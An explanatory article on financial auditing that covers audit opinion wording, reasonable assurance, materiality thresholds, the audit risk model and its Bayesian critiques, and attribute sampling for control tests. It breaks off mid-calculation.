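# Statistical sampling and reasonable assurance in financial audit opinions

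## What an audit opinion says and what it leaves uncertain

A financial audit is an independent examination of an organisation's accounts. It ends in a short signed report giving the auditor's opinion on whether the accounts present the organisation's finances fairly. A large company's accounts condense millions of transactions. Auditors compare only a small share of these with invoices, bank statements and other evidence, then draw a conclusion about the whole. One of their methods is statistical sampling, which lets them calculate how far a conclusion from a sample might be off. The opinion rests on reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement. An error or fraud is material if its size or kind could reasonably influence the people who rely on the accounts.

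The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs). More than 130 jurisdictions use the board's standards, according to its fact sheet on its revised fraud rules, *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies that sell securities to the public.

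### Who prepares the accounts, and who relies on the audit

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and the auditor gives an opinion on them. The PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the American standard on an auditor's general duties, makes management responsible for the accounts, "including their preparation". The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), which gives the board's reasons for the new standard, reports that the board added those three words after a commenter warned that some investors believe the auditor drafts the accounts. An American auditor who drafted them would break the independence rules.

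The company pays for the audit, but the main beneficiaries are outsiders. Under AS 1000 the auditor has a fundamental obligation to protect investors, and the standard also takes into account lenders, bondholders, other creditors and prospective shareholders. The idea goes back at least to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), which described the auditor as a "public watchdog" who owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and the investing public. Several commenters, mostly audit firms, feared that the PCAOB's wording would create a new legal duty to investors. The board replied that it was restating an existing obligation, but it did replace "audit client" with "company under audit" because commenters thought "client" misdescribed whom the auditor serves.

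### The working vocabulary

A *misstatement* is a difference, caused by error or fraud, between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require. It can be a wrong number, a missing note or an item under the wrong heading. A *population* is the full set of items the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about, such as every sale a company recorded in a year.

A *control* is a procedure the company runs to prevent or catch errors, such as requiring a second employee to approve each payment. In a *test of controls*, the auditor checks whether such a procedure worked throughout the period. In a *test of details*, the auditor checks individual recorded items against evidence, for instance a sale against the signed delivery note.

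### The sentences of a clean opinion

Auditors' reports follow a template. The American one is in the PCAOB's *AS 3101*. *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 700* (2026), issued by the Irish Auditing & Accounting Supervisory Authority (IAASA), reproduces the international one with some national additions. Both templates open with a sentence that names the company, lists the statements the auditor examined (balance sheet, income, cash flows and so on, with their notes) and gives the dates they cover. The auditor's opinion covers only those statements and notes. A clean opinion is not a forecast that the company will survive or a judgment of how well its managers run it.

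The opinion itself comes next. In the American version, the auditor writes that the financial statements "present fairly, in all material respects" the company's position, results and cash flows, in conformity with a named set of accounting rules. Almost every phrase limits or extends the commitment:

- *In our opinion* marks the statement as a professional judgement, which the auditor must be able to support with evidence.
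- *Present fairly* (or, in the international template, "give a true and fair view") asks for more than a tally of rules obeyed. In Ireland, IAASA does not let auditors conclude that accounts are true and fair solely because they follow the accounting standards and the law.
- *In all material respects* releases the auditor from responsibility for finding misstatements too small or trivial to matter to the accounts as a whole.
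- *In conformity with* ties the judgement to one rulebook. The same business could report different profits under another, and both sets of accounts could earn a clean opinion.

The next section gives the basis for the opinion. In it, the auditor states that management is responsible for the accounts, that the audit firm is responsible for its opinion on them, and that the firm must be independent of the company. In American reports, the auditor then explains that the standards "require that we plan and perform the audit to obtain reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether due to error or fraud. The auditor thus promises to look for material misstatement in a way that would probably find it, but does not guarantee that none exists.

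The American report discloses the sampling in a short phrase, which says that the auditor's procedures included "examining, on a test basis, evidence regarding the amounts and disclosures". Readers familiar with auditing will understand that the auditor left most items unexamined, but others could easily miss this. The international template has no such phrase, but it gives a blunter warning, absent from the American report, that reasonable assurance "is not a guarantee" that an audit will always detect a material misstatement. It also warns that auditors are more likely to miss a material misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error.

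Two further sentences limit what readers can infer from the report. Auditors who follow the ISAs write that they studied the company's controls to design their tests, not to give an opinion on whether those controls work. They omit this sentence if they were also hired to give that opinion. And where auditors describe the hardest judgements of the year, called critical audit matters in the US and key audit matters under the ISAs, they add that they give no separate opinion on any of them. The opinion covers the accounts as a whole, so readers cannot infer from it that a particular invoice, customer balance or branch is correct.

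Finally, the auditor states that the evidence gives a reasonable basis for the opinion, then signs and dates the report. Auditors who find a material misstatement that management will not correct, or who cannot get enough evidence, must modify the opinion. Neither report template includes a sample size, a confidence level or an estimate of the remaining error.

### How high is "high"?

IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026) defines reasonable assurance as "a high, but not absolute, level of assurance". Auditors reach it once they have enough evidence, of good enough quality, to reduce audit risk, the risk of giving a clean opinion on materially misstated accounts, to an acceptably low level. *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), explains it in the same words. The PCAOB's approach is similar. Its auditors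 reduce audit risk to an "appropriately low level" by applying due professional care, which covers diligence, integrity and a questioning attitude as well as gathering evidence.

This is somewhat circular, because assurance is high when risk is low, and risk is low enough when a competent auditor judges that it is. The standards set no percentage. IAASA treats the assessment of risk as a matter of professional judgement "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement", and lets auditors express the risk of material misstatement in percentages or in words. When the PCAOB rewrote its standard, one commenter asked for guidance on how to tell when audit risk was appropriately low. The board declined, saying the question was outside the scope of the standard.

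Auditors who use statistical sampling often work at 95% confidence, by convention. This means roughly that, if the misstatement in one population were above a chosen limit, at most 5 in 100 samples would look as reassuring as the one the auditor drew. The figure covers only the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample in a single test. It does not mean that the accounts have a 95% chance of being right, because it does not account for forged documents, poor estimates or populations the auditor never tested.

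A *review* provides limited assurance, the next level down. Companies commonly have their auditor review quarterly or half-yearly figures. The reviewer mostly questions managers and looks for figures that seem implausible next to earlier periods or related accounts, and does not ordinarily check records against outside evidence. The reviewer concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the figures are materially wrong. In an audit, the auditor states positively that the accounts are fair, which requires much more evidence.

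Checking everything would not give an auditor absolute assurance, which is certainty that no material misstatement exists. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives the example of an auditor who asks every customer on the books to confirm what they owe. That auditor will never learn about a debt the company left off the books. Auditors can also fail to recognise a misstatement in a document they examine, and examining every document does not prevent that.

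### Why an audit stops short of certainty

Some of the uncertainty is in the accounts themselves. Managers must estimate, for example, how much of what customers owe will never be paid, and a range of estimates may be acceptable. IAASA accepts that more auditing cannot remove this variability. Auditors can consider whether an estimate is reasonable and whether management's judgements lean suspiciously in one direction.

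Most audit evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Auditors depend on the company for much of it, and they cannot be certain that managers have handed over everything relevant. An audit is not an official investigation, so auditors have no power of search. They may accept a document as genuine unless they have reason to doubt it, and they are not expected to be experts in forgery.

People concealing fraud exploit these weaknesses. If several of them collude, they can produce an invoice, a delivery note and a confirming letter that agree with one another, and the auditor's test will then pass false items as valid. Such fraud is hardest to detect when senior managers take part, because they can override controls the auditor might otherwise rely on. People disagree about how suspicious auditors should be. In 2000, an expert panel recommended a phase of forensic-style work in which auditors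 would presume that managers might be lying, colluding and falsifying documents. An investor group later reminded the PCAOB of this recommendation, but the board kept its position that auditors should assume neither honesty nor dishonesty.

Time and cost set the last limit. According to IAASA, difficulty or expense alone never excuses an auditor for skipping a procedure that has no alternative, or for settling for weak evidence. But financial information loses value as it ages, and its users expect an opinion within a reasonable time and at a reasonable cost. They cannot also expect the auditor to treat every record as false until proven true. Auditors therefore concentrate on the areas where they most expect material misstatement, do less elsewhere, and use tests to draw conclusions about whole populations.

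Under IAASA's standard, the later discovery of a material misstatement does not by itself show that the auditor failed to follow the rules. Compliance depends on whether the auditor's procedures, evidence and report were adequate in the circumstances. This is fair to a careful auditor deceived by a forger. But outsiders see the report and not the working papers, so when a misstatement is discovered, they usually cannot tell whether the auditor did the work properly.

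Standard-setters have recently become wary of emphasising these limits. The PCAOB's older rules included the statement that "the auditor is not an insurer" and a warning that the report is no guarantee, but the board left both out of AS 1000. A number of commenters, again mostly audit firms, wanted such language restored because they thought investors would otherwise expect too much. One worried that auditors might now face a new standard between reasonable and absolute assurance. The board answered that the meaning of reasonable assurance had not changed and needed no further explanation. The IAASB has moved in a similar direction. Its revised fraud standard, which applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, separates the auditor's duties from the limits of an audit and makes clear that the limits do not reduce the duties. The firms have a point about candour, since readers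 of the American report now have only the phrases "reasonable assurance" and "on a test basis" to go on. The opposing concern is that auditors who read at length about what they cannot detect may look less hard for it.

### The case for examining only a part

As the volume of business transactions grew, checking every entry became impractical, and auditors came to rely on *test-checking*, the examination of a selection. In its sampling standard, the PCAOB justifies this practice on economic grounds. Some uncertainty is implicit in the notion of a "reasonable basis" for an opinion. Whether to accept it depends on the cost and time of examining all the data and the harm that could follow from a wrong decision based on a sample. If these factors don't justify accepting some uncertainty, the auditor's only alternative is to examine everything, but the board considers that this is seldom the case.

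The comparison also applies within a single account. Suppose a company has three customers who each owe it tens of millions and 40,000 who owe a few hundred each. An error in one of the large balances could be material on its own, and checking three balances takes little work, so the auditor should examine all three. Examining all 40,000 small balances would take a lot of work, and missing an error in any one of them would do little harm, so a sample makes sense there.

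The standard gives no formula for weighing the cost of more testing against the harm of missing a misstatement. The company pays for additional testing, while investors and creditors bear much of the loss if the auditor misses something. The PCAOB lists keeping audit costs low among the pressures that can bias an auditor's judgement, along with avoiding conflict with management and finishing before the filing deadline. An auditor deciding whether a sample is enough therefore has some reason to prefer less testing, even though the decision also affects investors and creditors, who take no part in it.

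## How much error and how much risk the auditor accepts

An auditor plans the work around how much misstatement would matter and how large a chance of missing it is acceptable. A company might issue 4 million sales invoices in a year, totalling $800m, and make a pre-tax profit of $80m. A mistake in one invoice, which is for $200 on average, makes no difference to anybody outside the company, so the auditor has to decide how large the mistakes would have to be in total before an investor might care.

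### From profit to three thresholds

Auditors usually start by taking a percentage of a headline figure, called a benchmark. For a profit-seeking company, the benchmark is often pre-tax profit and the percentage is often 5%. The result, $4m in this case, is the *overall materiality*. It equals 0.5% of sales, or an average error of $1 per invoice.

The auditor then sets a lower working figure, *performance materiality*, so that small misstatements do not add up to a material one. A common choice is 75% of overall materiality, which here is $3m. Auditors need not keep a tally of errors that are *clearly trivial*. Many firms set that threshold at up to 5% of overall materiality, which here is $200,000. The threshold applies to errors after the auditor has scaled them up from the sample, so a $20 mistake on one sampled invoice is not trivial if thousands of unsampled invoices probably contain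 the same mistake.

| Threshold | Calculation | Amount | Origin of the percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall materiality | 5% of $80m profit | $4m | Firm convention; an example in ISA 320 |
| Performance materiality | 75% of $4m | $3m | Firm convention |
| Clearly trivial | 5% of $4m | $200,000 | Firm convention |

The standards require auditors to set the first two thresholds but let them choose the percentages. The AUASB's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2015), the Australian edition of the international standard ISA 320, gives examples of what an auditor might choose: 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a non-profit body. Higher or lower percentages may be appropriate in either case. The PCAOB's *Consideration of Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), since renumbered AS 2105, requires a specific dollar amount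 that takes account of the company's earnings, and contains no percentages.

The American standard also has no separate term for performance materiality. The PCAOB uses *tolerable misstatement*, the most misstatement the auditor will accept in one account or sampled population, and requires auditors to set it below overall materiality. To keep the example simple, the auditor here uses the full $3m as the tolerable misstatement for sales. An auditor who sampled only part of the sales account would ordinarily choose a lower figure for that part, because the rest could contain errors too.

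Choosing the benchmark takes as much judgement as choosing the percentage. Auditors are meant to consider what readers of the accounts need. They may assume that those readers know something about business, study the accounts with reasonable care and understand that auditors work to a level of materiality. If profit varies a lot, revenue may be a better benchmark. If an owner takes most of the profit as salary, the auditor may add the salary back. For a public body, total cost may make more sense than profit.

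Auditors may also use a "normalised" profit when an exceptional event has distorted the year's figure. Suppose a factory closure cut this company's profit from $80m to $8m. Then 5% of reported profit would be $400,000, while 5% of normalised profit would still be $4m. There is a decent argument for the larger figure, since the business has not shrunk to a tenth of its size. But using it can also lead auditors to accept large errors. Dwyer, Brennan and Kirwan (2022), in *Audit Materiality and Audit Effort*, describe the case of Enron, the energy company that later collapsed. For 1997 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, used normalised income to set a threshold of $55m. Enron left $51m of errors uncorrected that year, which was below the threshold but almost half its reported net income of $105m.

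Auditors often set materiality before the year ends, using a forecast, and must reconsider it if the forecast proves wrong. If the example company earned $60m instead of $80m, the same percentages would give an overall materiality of $3m and a performance materiality of $2.25m. The auditor would then have to decide whether tests designed around the old figures were still enough.

### Room for errors that add up

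An auditor who planned only to catch single misstatements of $4m could miss smaller ones that add up to a material amount. Suppose the company has overstated its sales by $2.5m and left $2m of unpaid bills off the books. Neither error is material on its own, but together they inflate profit by $4.5m. The auditor must also allow for errors that no test will find, whose size is unknown.

The $1m gap between overall and performance materiality is an allowance for both problems. It lowers the probability that uncorrected and undetected misstatements together exceed $4m. Both standards require auditors to make that probability "appropriately low", again without giving a number. The gap is no guarantee, because both errors in the example are also below $3m. But a sample designed to detect a $3m misstatement is larger than one designed to detect a $4m misstatement, so it is more likely to expose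 one of $2.5m.

The gap should be larger when the auditor expects more errors. A history of errors or weak controls calls for a lower performance materiality, perhaps 50% of the overall figure, or $2m. The *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), found that three of the eight firms it covered recommended a lower figure in the first year with a new client, when the auditor knows the company least. Auditors of corporate groups also need to set a lower materiality for each subsidiary than for the whole group. In one of the 32 audits it examined, the FRC called it inappropriate that the team had given a subsidiary the same materiality as the whole group, which left no allowance for errors elsewhere.

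### When a small sum is material

*Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), warns companies and auditors not to judge whether errors are material by a percentage alone. In its opening example, a company's errors overstate its net income by 4%, and its managers and auditor leave them in because nothing is wrong by more than 5%. The SEC staff answered that they may not assume this makes the errors immaterial. The staff accepted a 5% rule of thumb as a first step, but wrote that exclusive reliance on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

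The bulletin is staff guidance, not a rule of the Commission, but it is based on a Supreme Court test. Under that test, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, had already refused to replace this kind of judgement with general numerical thresholds because it believed no formula could account for everything an experienced person would consider.

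Suppose the auditor finds that the example company recorded $1m of January's sales in December. The error is 1.25% of profit and a quarter of overall materiality. It could still be material if it let the company report the $80m profit that analysts had forecast when it actually earned $79m, kept the company within the terms of a loan, or triggered a bonus for its managers. The SEC staff's other examples include errors that turn a loss into a profit, hide a change in a trend, conceal an unlawful transaction, or overstate the results of a division that managers have promoted as important to the business.

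Intent also matters in judging whether a misstatement is material. Managers who know that their auditor uses a 5% threshold could overstate profit by 4.9% and call the difference immaterial. The staff thought investors would regard that practice as significant. Bad intent does not automatically make a misstatement material, but managers who deliberately change a figure presumably expect someone to react to it. Even an immaterial misstatement, if deliberate, may break the separate legal duty to keep accurate books. An auditor who finds such a violation must make sure that the audit committee, the board members who oversee the audit, knows about it.

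Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reported that experts saw no reason to rewrite the bulletin after 25 years, although one of them was its architect, former SEC chief accountant Lynn Turner.

Auditors can apply these considerations to an error once they have found it, but searching for errors that matter only because of their nature is much harder. The PCAOB and the AUASB both accept that designing tests to find such errors is ordinarily not practical. An auditor can set a lower threshold for a sensitive account, such as dealings with companies that the directors own. For other accounts, a sample designed to detect $3m of misstatement will probably miss a single false invoice for $50,000, even if an investor would want to know about it.

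### The thresholds auditors choose in practice

Unlike American auditors, British auditors of large listed companies have to publish their materiality, because in 2012 the FRC became the first standard-setter to require it. Researchers can therefore see the materiality levels that these firms set by judgement.

The FRC reviewed audits by the six largest UK firms in 2013, and IAS Plus' *FRC publishes thematic review of auditors' materiality judgements* (2013) reported that in most cases the auditors had set materiality at the maximum their firm allowed, whatever risks they had identified. If the riskiest and safest companies both get the maximum, the auditors' judgement seems to add little.

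By 2017 several firms had tightened their guidance, but firms still disagreed widely. Of the eight firms the FRC examined, two allowed 3% to 5% of pre-tax profit for listed companies and other organisations of public interest, while three allowed 5% to 10%. For the example company, the stricter range gives an overall materiality of $2.4m to $4m and the looser one gives $4m to $8m. The firms also used different percentages for performance materiality, which widens the gap. A stricter firm could have tested the company's accounts to a threshold as low as $960,000, and a looser one to a threshold as high as $6.4m. A clean opinion from either firm would use the same words, "in all material respects".

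Auditors' choices vary less than this guidance allows. The FRC found that auditors of the FTSE 350, the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange's main market, most often used 5% when their benchmark was profit. The firm it had identified as the most aggressive in 2013 had become the most cautious, going below 5% in about half of these audits. The FRC does not support a blanket 5%, though some audit committee chairs said they took comfort from a "standard" figure. According to Board Agenda, 17% of the chairs in the review had neither discussed nor challenged the auditor's materiality, and the auditors had not told a further 8% what it was.

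The 75% in the running example is also typical. It was the most common percentage for performance materiality in the FRC's *Snapshot 2*, a 2023 analysis of 396 audit reports issued during 2021. Firms differed here too, and one used 50% in more than a third of its sampled reports. For 46% of FTSE 100 companies, auditors based overall materiality on profit adjusted to exclude items such as one-off costs. Profit benchmarks of all kinds had become less common since 2015, and more auditors were using equity, which is a company's assets minus its debts.

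Enron is a reason to treat adjusted profit with some suspicion. Dwyer and colleagues cite earlier research by Hallman and others in which 61% of UK audits used an adjusted benchmark, and the adjustment raised the materiality threshold 88% of the time. A higher threshold normally means less testing. Dwyer and colleagues examined 328 FTSE 350 audits for 2015 and found that audit fees, their stand-in for effort, were lower where materiality was higher relative to the company's assets. But fees were higher where the auditor used an adjusted benchmark. They attribute this to the extra work that unusual events require, which may outweigh the savings from a higher threshold. Fees are an imperfect measure of effort because they also reflect hourly rates and a premium for risk.

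American evidence comes from documents that the eight largest audit firms gave to PCAOB inspectors. Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, in *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgements*, found that materiality amounts varied with several measures of company size, including revenue and assets, rather than simply following rules of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax income. Looser materiality went with fewer audit hours as well as lower fees, which makes the British result, based on fees alone, more believable.

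Materiality appears to depend partly on who the auditor is, not only on what investors care about. Fernandes (2025), in *Materiality Level in Auditing*, a master's dissertation on FTSE 350 companies from 2015 to 2022, found that a change of auditor often coincided with a change in the materiality level and the benchmark. Falling revenue or profit had no significant relationship with adjustments to materiality. Some companies may also have changed in other ways when they switched auditors, but the pattern fits the wide differences in audit firms' guidance. The $4m in the example is reasonable, but another competent auditor could reasonably have chosen $3m or $6m.

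### The audit risk model

After deciding to look for a misstatement of $3m in sales, the auditor must decide how large a chance of missing it to accept. The PCAOB's risk standards, printed in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Auditing Standards* (2010), divide audit risk into the company's part and the auditor's part. The company's part is the risk that a material misstatement arises and the company's controls fail to stop it. The auditor's part, called *detection risk*, is the risk that the audit procedures also miss it. Auditors can only assess the company's part, but they can reduce detection risk by doing more or better work.

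In an appendix to its sampling standard, AS 2315, the PCAOB sets this out as a multiplication:

**AR = IR × CR × AP × TD**

The formula applies to one *assertion*, a specific claim implied by an account, such as the claim that the recorded sales really took place. Its terms are:

- **AR, audit risk:** the acceptable risk that a misstatement equal to the tolerable amount remains undetected after all the auditor's work. In the example, that amount is $3m.
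- **IR, inherent risk:** how susceptible the assertion is to material misstatement, supposing there were no controls. Complicated contracts carry more inherent risk than cash sales at fixed prices.
- **CR, control risk:** the risk that the company's controls fail to prevent or catch such a misstatement. If the auditor thinks they would stop it about half the time, CR is 50%.
- **AP, analytical procedures risk:** the risk that the auditor's other checks miss the misstatement, given that it has occurred and slipped past the controls. These checks are mostly *analytical procedures*, such as comparing recorded sales with the quantity of goods shipped multiplied by their prices.
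- **TD, test of details risk:** the acceptable risk that the sample of individual items looks satisfactory even though the misstatement is there and everything else has missed it.

The auditor chooses AR, assesses the next three terms and solves for the last one:

**TD = AR ÷ (IR × CR × AP)**

Suppose the auditor accepts an AR of 5% and sets IR at its maximum of 1. If the auditor has no evidence that the controls work and performs no analytical procedures, CR and AP are also 1. Then TD is 0.05 ÷ (1 × 1 × 1), or 5%. All the assurance must come from the sample, so it must be large enough that the auditor would miss a $3m misstatement no more than one time in twenty.

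If CR and AP are both 50%, TD is 0.05 ÷ 0.25, or 20%. If both are 30%, TD rises to 0.05 ÷ 0.09, or about 55%, which permits a smaller sample. At 55%, the auditor accepts a sample that would miss a $3m misstatement more often than not, because the controls and analytical procedures together should already have caught 91% of such misstatements.

The PCAOB's own illustration covers more combinations, all with AR at 5% and IR at 1:

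| | AP 10% | AP 30% | AP 50% | AP 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CR 10%** | none needed | none needed | none needed | 50% |
| **CR 30%** | none needed | 55% | 33% | 16% |
| **CR 50%** | none needed | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| **CR 100%** | 50% | 16% | 10% | 5% |

Where the table has "none needed", the controls and analytical procedures have already brought the risk down to 5% or less, so the auditor may not need a test of details. CR is never zero, because the PCAOB assumes that no control works perfectly. To set CR below 100%, the auditor needs evidence that the controls were effective.

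The 5% for AR is also an illustration, but Donald Leslie of the Canadian audit firm Clarkson Gordon remarked in 1984 that it seemed to have become a standard. It applies to a single assertion, and the appendix has no rule for combining the risks for several assertions into a figure for the accounts as a whole. The appendix also treats non-sampling risk, such as the chance that an auditor misreads a document, as negligible, so any such risk is additional to the 5%.

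### Are the factors independent?

Multiplying the four risks works if each one is conditional on those before it. AP, for instance, must be the chance of missing a misstatement that has got past the controls. The PCAOB defines it that way in an appendix, but also calls the risks "independent" there, and an auditor who assesses each one separately can get the combined risk badly wrong.

Imagine a sales manager who invents customers. To get past the controls, the manager also falsifies the shipping records so sales and shipments still agree. The auditor has assessed CR and AP at 50% each and therefore accepts a TD of 20%. But the comparison with shipments is useless for this kind of misstatement, so AP is really 100%. The actual risk is 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.2, or 10%, twice what the auditor intended.

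Inherent risk and control risk are also connected. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 1* (2000), Richard Dusenbury, Jane Reimers and Stephen Wheeler gave the example of two firms with identical controls, one of which is inherently more prone to misstatement. An auditor who looks only at the controls will assess control risk as the same for both. It should be higher for the riskier firm, because the same controls have more and larger misstatements to catch and are more likely to miss a material one.

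Practising auditors seem to recognise that inherent and control risk are connected. Messier and Austen (2000), in *Research Summary 2*, gave 124 senior auditors and managers eight cases that varied the inherent risk factors and the results of control tests. Their assessments of the two risks rose and fell together. Dusenbury and colleagues likewise found that auditors based later risk assessments on earlier ones. These findings don't establish that auditors adjust by the right amount, but they do counter the claim that using the formula forces auditors to treat the risks as unrelated.

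### Where the numbers come from

Nobody observes inherent risk directly, because companies do not run without controls. In *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, the accounting scholar William Kinney (1984) imagined asking an airport security worker how many passengers would carry guns onto planes if there were no checks. The worker cannot know, because the airport has always had checks and passengers leave guns at home when they expect an X-ray machine. Kinney thought the worker could more sensibly estimate the chance that a departing plane has a gun on board, and that auditors should likewise assess inherent and control risk together.

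Combining them removes one guess but leaves others, and moderate mistakes have large effects. If the auditor assesses CR and AP at 30% each and accepts a TD of 55%, but CR and AP are really 50% each, the actual audit risk is about 14% instead of 5%. An auditor could easily mistake a 50% risk for a 30% one, and the formula would still produce a precise-looking TD that the auditor could use to calculate an exact sample size.

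### The risk after a clean result

A deeper objection is that the product measures a different probability from the one an auditor needs when about to sign. It is the probability, calculated in advance, that a misstatement will occur and that every defence will miss it. The auditor wants to know how likely it is that the accounts are misstated, given that the tests have found nothing. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, showed that the two probabilities can differ greatly.

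In one of Leslie's examples, IR is 75%, CR is 30%, AP is 40% and TD is 25%. Among 10,000 sets of accounts with these risks, material misstatements would arise in 7,500. The controls would miss 2,250 of these, the analytical procedures would miss 900 of those 2,250, and the samples would miss 225 of those 900. That is 2.25% of the original 10,000, the product of the four percentages in the formula.

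But the auditor does not sign all 10,000. Clean results come from those 225 and from the 2,500 accounts that were correct to begin with. Of these 2,725, about 8.3% contain a material misstatement, nearly four times what the product suggests. In the notation of AS 2315, the risk after a clean result is:

**(IR × CR × AP × TD) ÷ [(IR × CR × AP × TD) + (1 − IR)]**

This applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. A study group of the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants had already recommended it. To reduce the risk to 3% in this example, Leslie's formula requires a sample more than twice as large as the simple product does.

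If the PCAOB table's IR of 1 were taken as a belief about the company, it would mean that the accounts are certain to be misstated, and no amount of clean evidence could reassure the auditor. Setting IR to 1 therefore makes sense only as a cautious planning assumption. It is usually cautious enough, since Leslie's figures show that the product then overstates the risk after a clean result as long as the real chance of misstatement is no more than about one half. It understates the risk for companies that are more likely than not to have a material misstatement, which are the ones where a wrong opinion is most likely.

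Kinney agreed with most of this but thought Leslie's formula also understated the risk, because correct accounts sometimes fail a test. If 5% of them fail the analytical procedures and 10% of the rest fail the sampling test, fewer correct accounts pass both, and the risk in the example rises from 8.3% to about 9.5%. Kinney also noted that all these formulas cover only two possibilities, no net error or an error just large enough to be intolerable, but he doubted that allowing for amounts in between would change sample sizes much.

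Kinney defended the simple product on practical grounds. An auditor who expects a material misstatement would probably not run a test designed to confirm that the account is fine. The sensible course is to estimate the error and have the company correct it, so the product should seldom be used where it is most misleading. Kinney had also heard of a firm that rejected the formula because it produced samples that were too large, but never of critics who rejected it because they wanted larger ones.

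### Measuring the evidence instead

Recent Bayesian work tries to measure how strongly a sample supports the auditor's conclusion. *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence* (Derks, de Swart and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an auditor who wants to know whether at most 3% of a company's purchase orders have an incorrect signature. The auditor checks 99 orders and finds no mistakes. A conventional significance test can only produce evidence against the hypothesis that the rate is 3% or less. In this case it produces no such evidence, but it cannot show that the sample supports the hypothesis.

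Auditors can instead calculate the risk of wrongly accepting the population. If 3% of the signatures were incorrect, a sample of 99 would contain no incorrect signatures about 4.9% of the time (0.97⁹⁹). This figure is useful, but it measures how often such a sample would occur, not the probability that 3% of the purchase orders have incorrect signatures.

Derks and colleagues recommend the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the sample is under one hypothesis than under another. In a simple version, the auditor compares a population with no errors to one with an error rate of exactly 3%. A clean sample is certain in the first and has a 4.9% chance in the second, so it favours the error-free population by about 20 to 1. Their version compares all error rates up to 3% with all rates above it, so the auditor must first specify how plausible each rate is.

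The same reasoning explains Leslie's result. Before any evidence, the odds in that example were 3 to 1 in favour of a misstatement. All the defences together would miss a misstatement 3% of the time (0.30 × 0.40 × 0.25), so a clean result is about 33 times more probable if the accounts are correct than if they are misstated. This strong evidence reduces the odds to 0.09 to 1, but because they started so high, the probability of a misstatement is still 8.3%.

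Derks and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian methods are still rare in audit practice. The methods also still involve guesswork, because someone must supply the starting odds. One method in the software manual *Package 'jfa'* derives these odds from the auditor's assessments of inherent and control risk, the same figures that critics of the older formula distrust. The advantage is that the calculation uses these figures in the right place and produces a probability relevant to the audit opinion.

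### A planning aid

Some auditors find the model useful for planning, but the PCAOB says it is "not intended to be a mathematical formula including all factors". An auditor who never writes down a percentage still trusts the controls to some degree when choosing a sample, and writing the percentage down at least lets a colleague challenge it.

Leslie's answer to this defence was that if an auditor plans with one model of risk and would need another to judge the results, the planned work may turn out to be too little, and the auditor may never notice, because a clean sample gives no reason to recalculate. That is a fair criticism of anyone who reads the 5% as the chance that the signed accounts are wrong. The formula is easier to defend as a guide to whether a sample should be larger or smaller. Neither Leslie nor Kinney disputes that weaker controls call for a larger sample and that good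 evidence from elsewhere permits a smaller one. Even used this way, the formula depends heavily on the auditor's assessment of controls. If there are no analytical procedures to rely on, lowering CR from 100% to 30% raises the acceptable risk in the test of details from 5% to 16%, so the auditor examines fewer invoices.

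## Testing controls, including automated ones

If the auditor of the example company can justify lowering control risk from 100% to 30%, and expects to find no errors, the sample of invoices shrinks by about 40%.

Evidence about a control can replace this much checking because the control acts on every item. Suppose billing clerks compare each invoice with the signed delivery note and initial the invoice before sending it. Evidence that they made the comparison reliably all year bears on all 4 million invoices, whereas the auditor's own check of an invoice against its delivery note concerns that one invoice.

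Testing controls is worthwhile only if it costs less than it saves in other audit work. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* covers audits in which the auditor also gives an opinion on the company's controls over financial reporting. Even in these audits, auditors of smaller, simpler companies may choose not to rely on controls to reduce their other testing.

The same tests can support the opinions on controls and on the financial statements, although they cover different periods. The opinion on controls applies to the last day of the year, but an auditor who wants to do less work on January's sales needs evidence about January. A control that the company repaired in November may therefore be good enough for the opinion on controls but useless for reducing the work on January's sales.

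Auditors start from the accounts where a material misstatement is reasonably possible and test only the controls that address that risk. Sometimes a single company-wide control, such as a detailed monthly review of margins, is precise enough that they need not test others for the same risk. The PCAOB warns that controls usually fail more often against fraud than against error, so auditors should look at controls that could stop managers from overriding the others.

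### Sixty clean items

Auditors can use *attribute sampling* to test a manual control that leaves a record. Each sampled item either passes or fails, and a failure is called a *deviation*. Here the auditor picks invoices from the whole year and looks for evidence that a clerk made the comparison.

The auditor first sets a *tolerable rate*, the highest deviation rate that would still justify the planned reliance on the control. In its sampling standard, AS 2315, the PCAOB suggests 5% or less for an auditor who wants to rely heavily on the control and performs no other tests of it. It suggests that 10% or more may be reasonable for an auditor who plans to rely on the control less or has other evidence.

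In the board's example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor finds no deviations in 60 items. The board considers the sampling risk acceptably low. It shows no calculation, but the arithmetic is short. If the true deviation rate were exactly 5%, each item would have a 95% chance of passing, and the chance that all 60 passed would be:

**0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%**

At any higher deviation rate, a clean sample would be even less likely. The calculation does not use the total number of invoices, so the answer would be nearly the same for 40,000 invoices as for 4 million.

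Now suppose one of the 60 invoices fails. The auditor needs the chance of finding no more than one deviation, again assuming a true rate of 5%:

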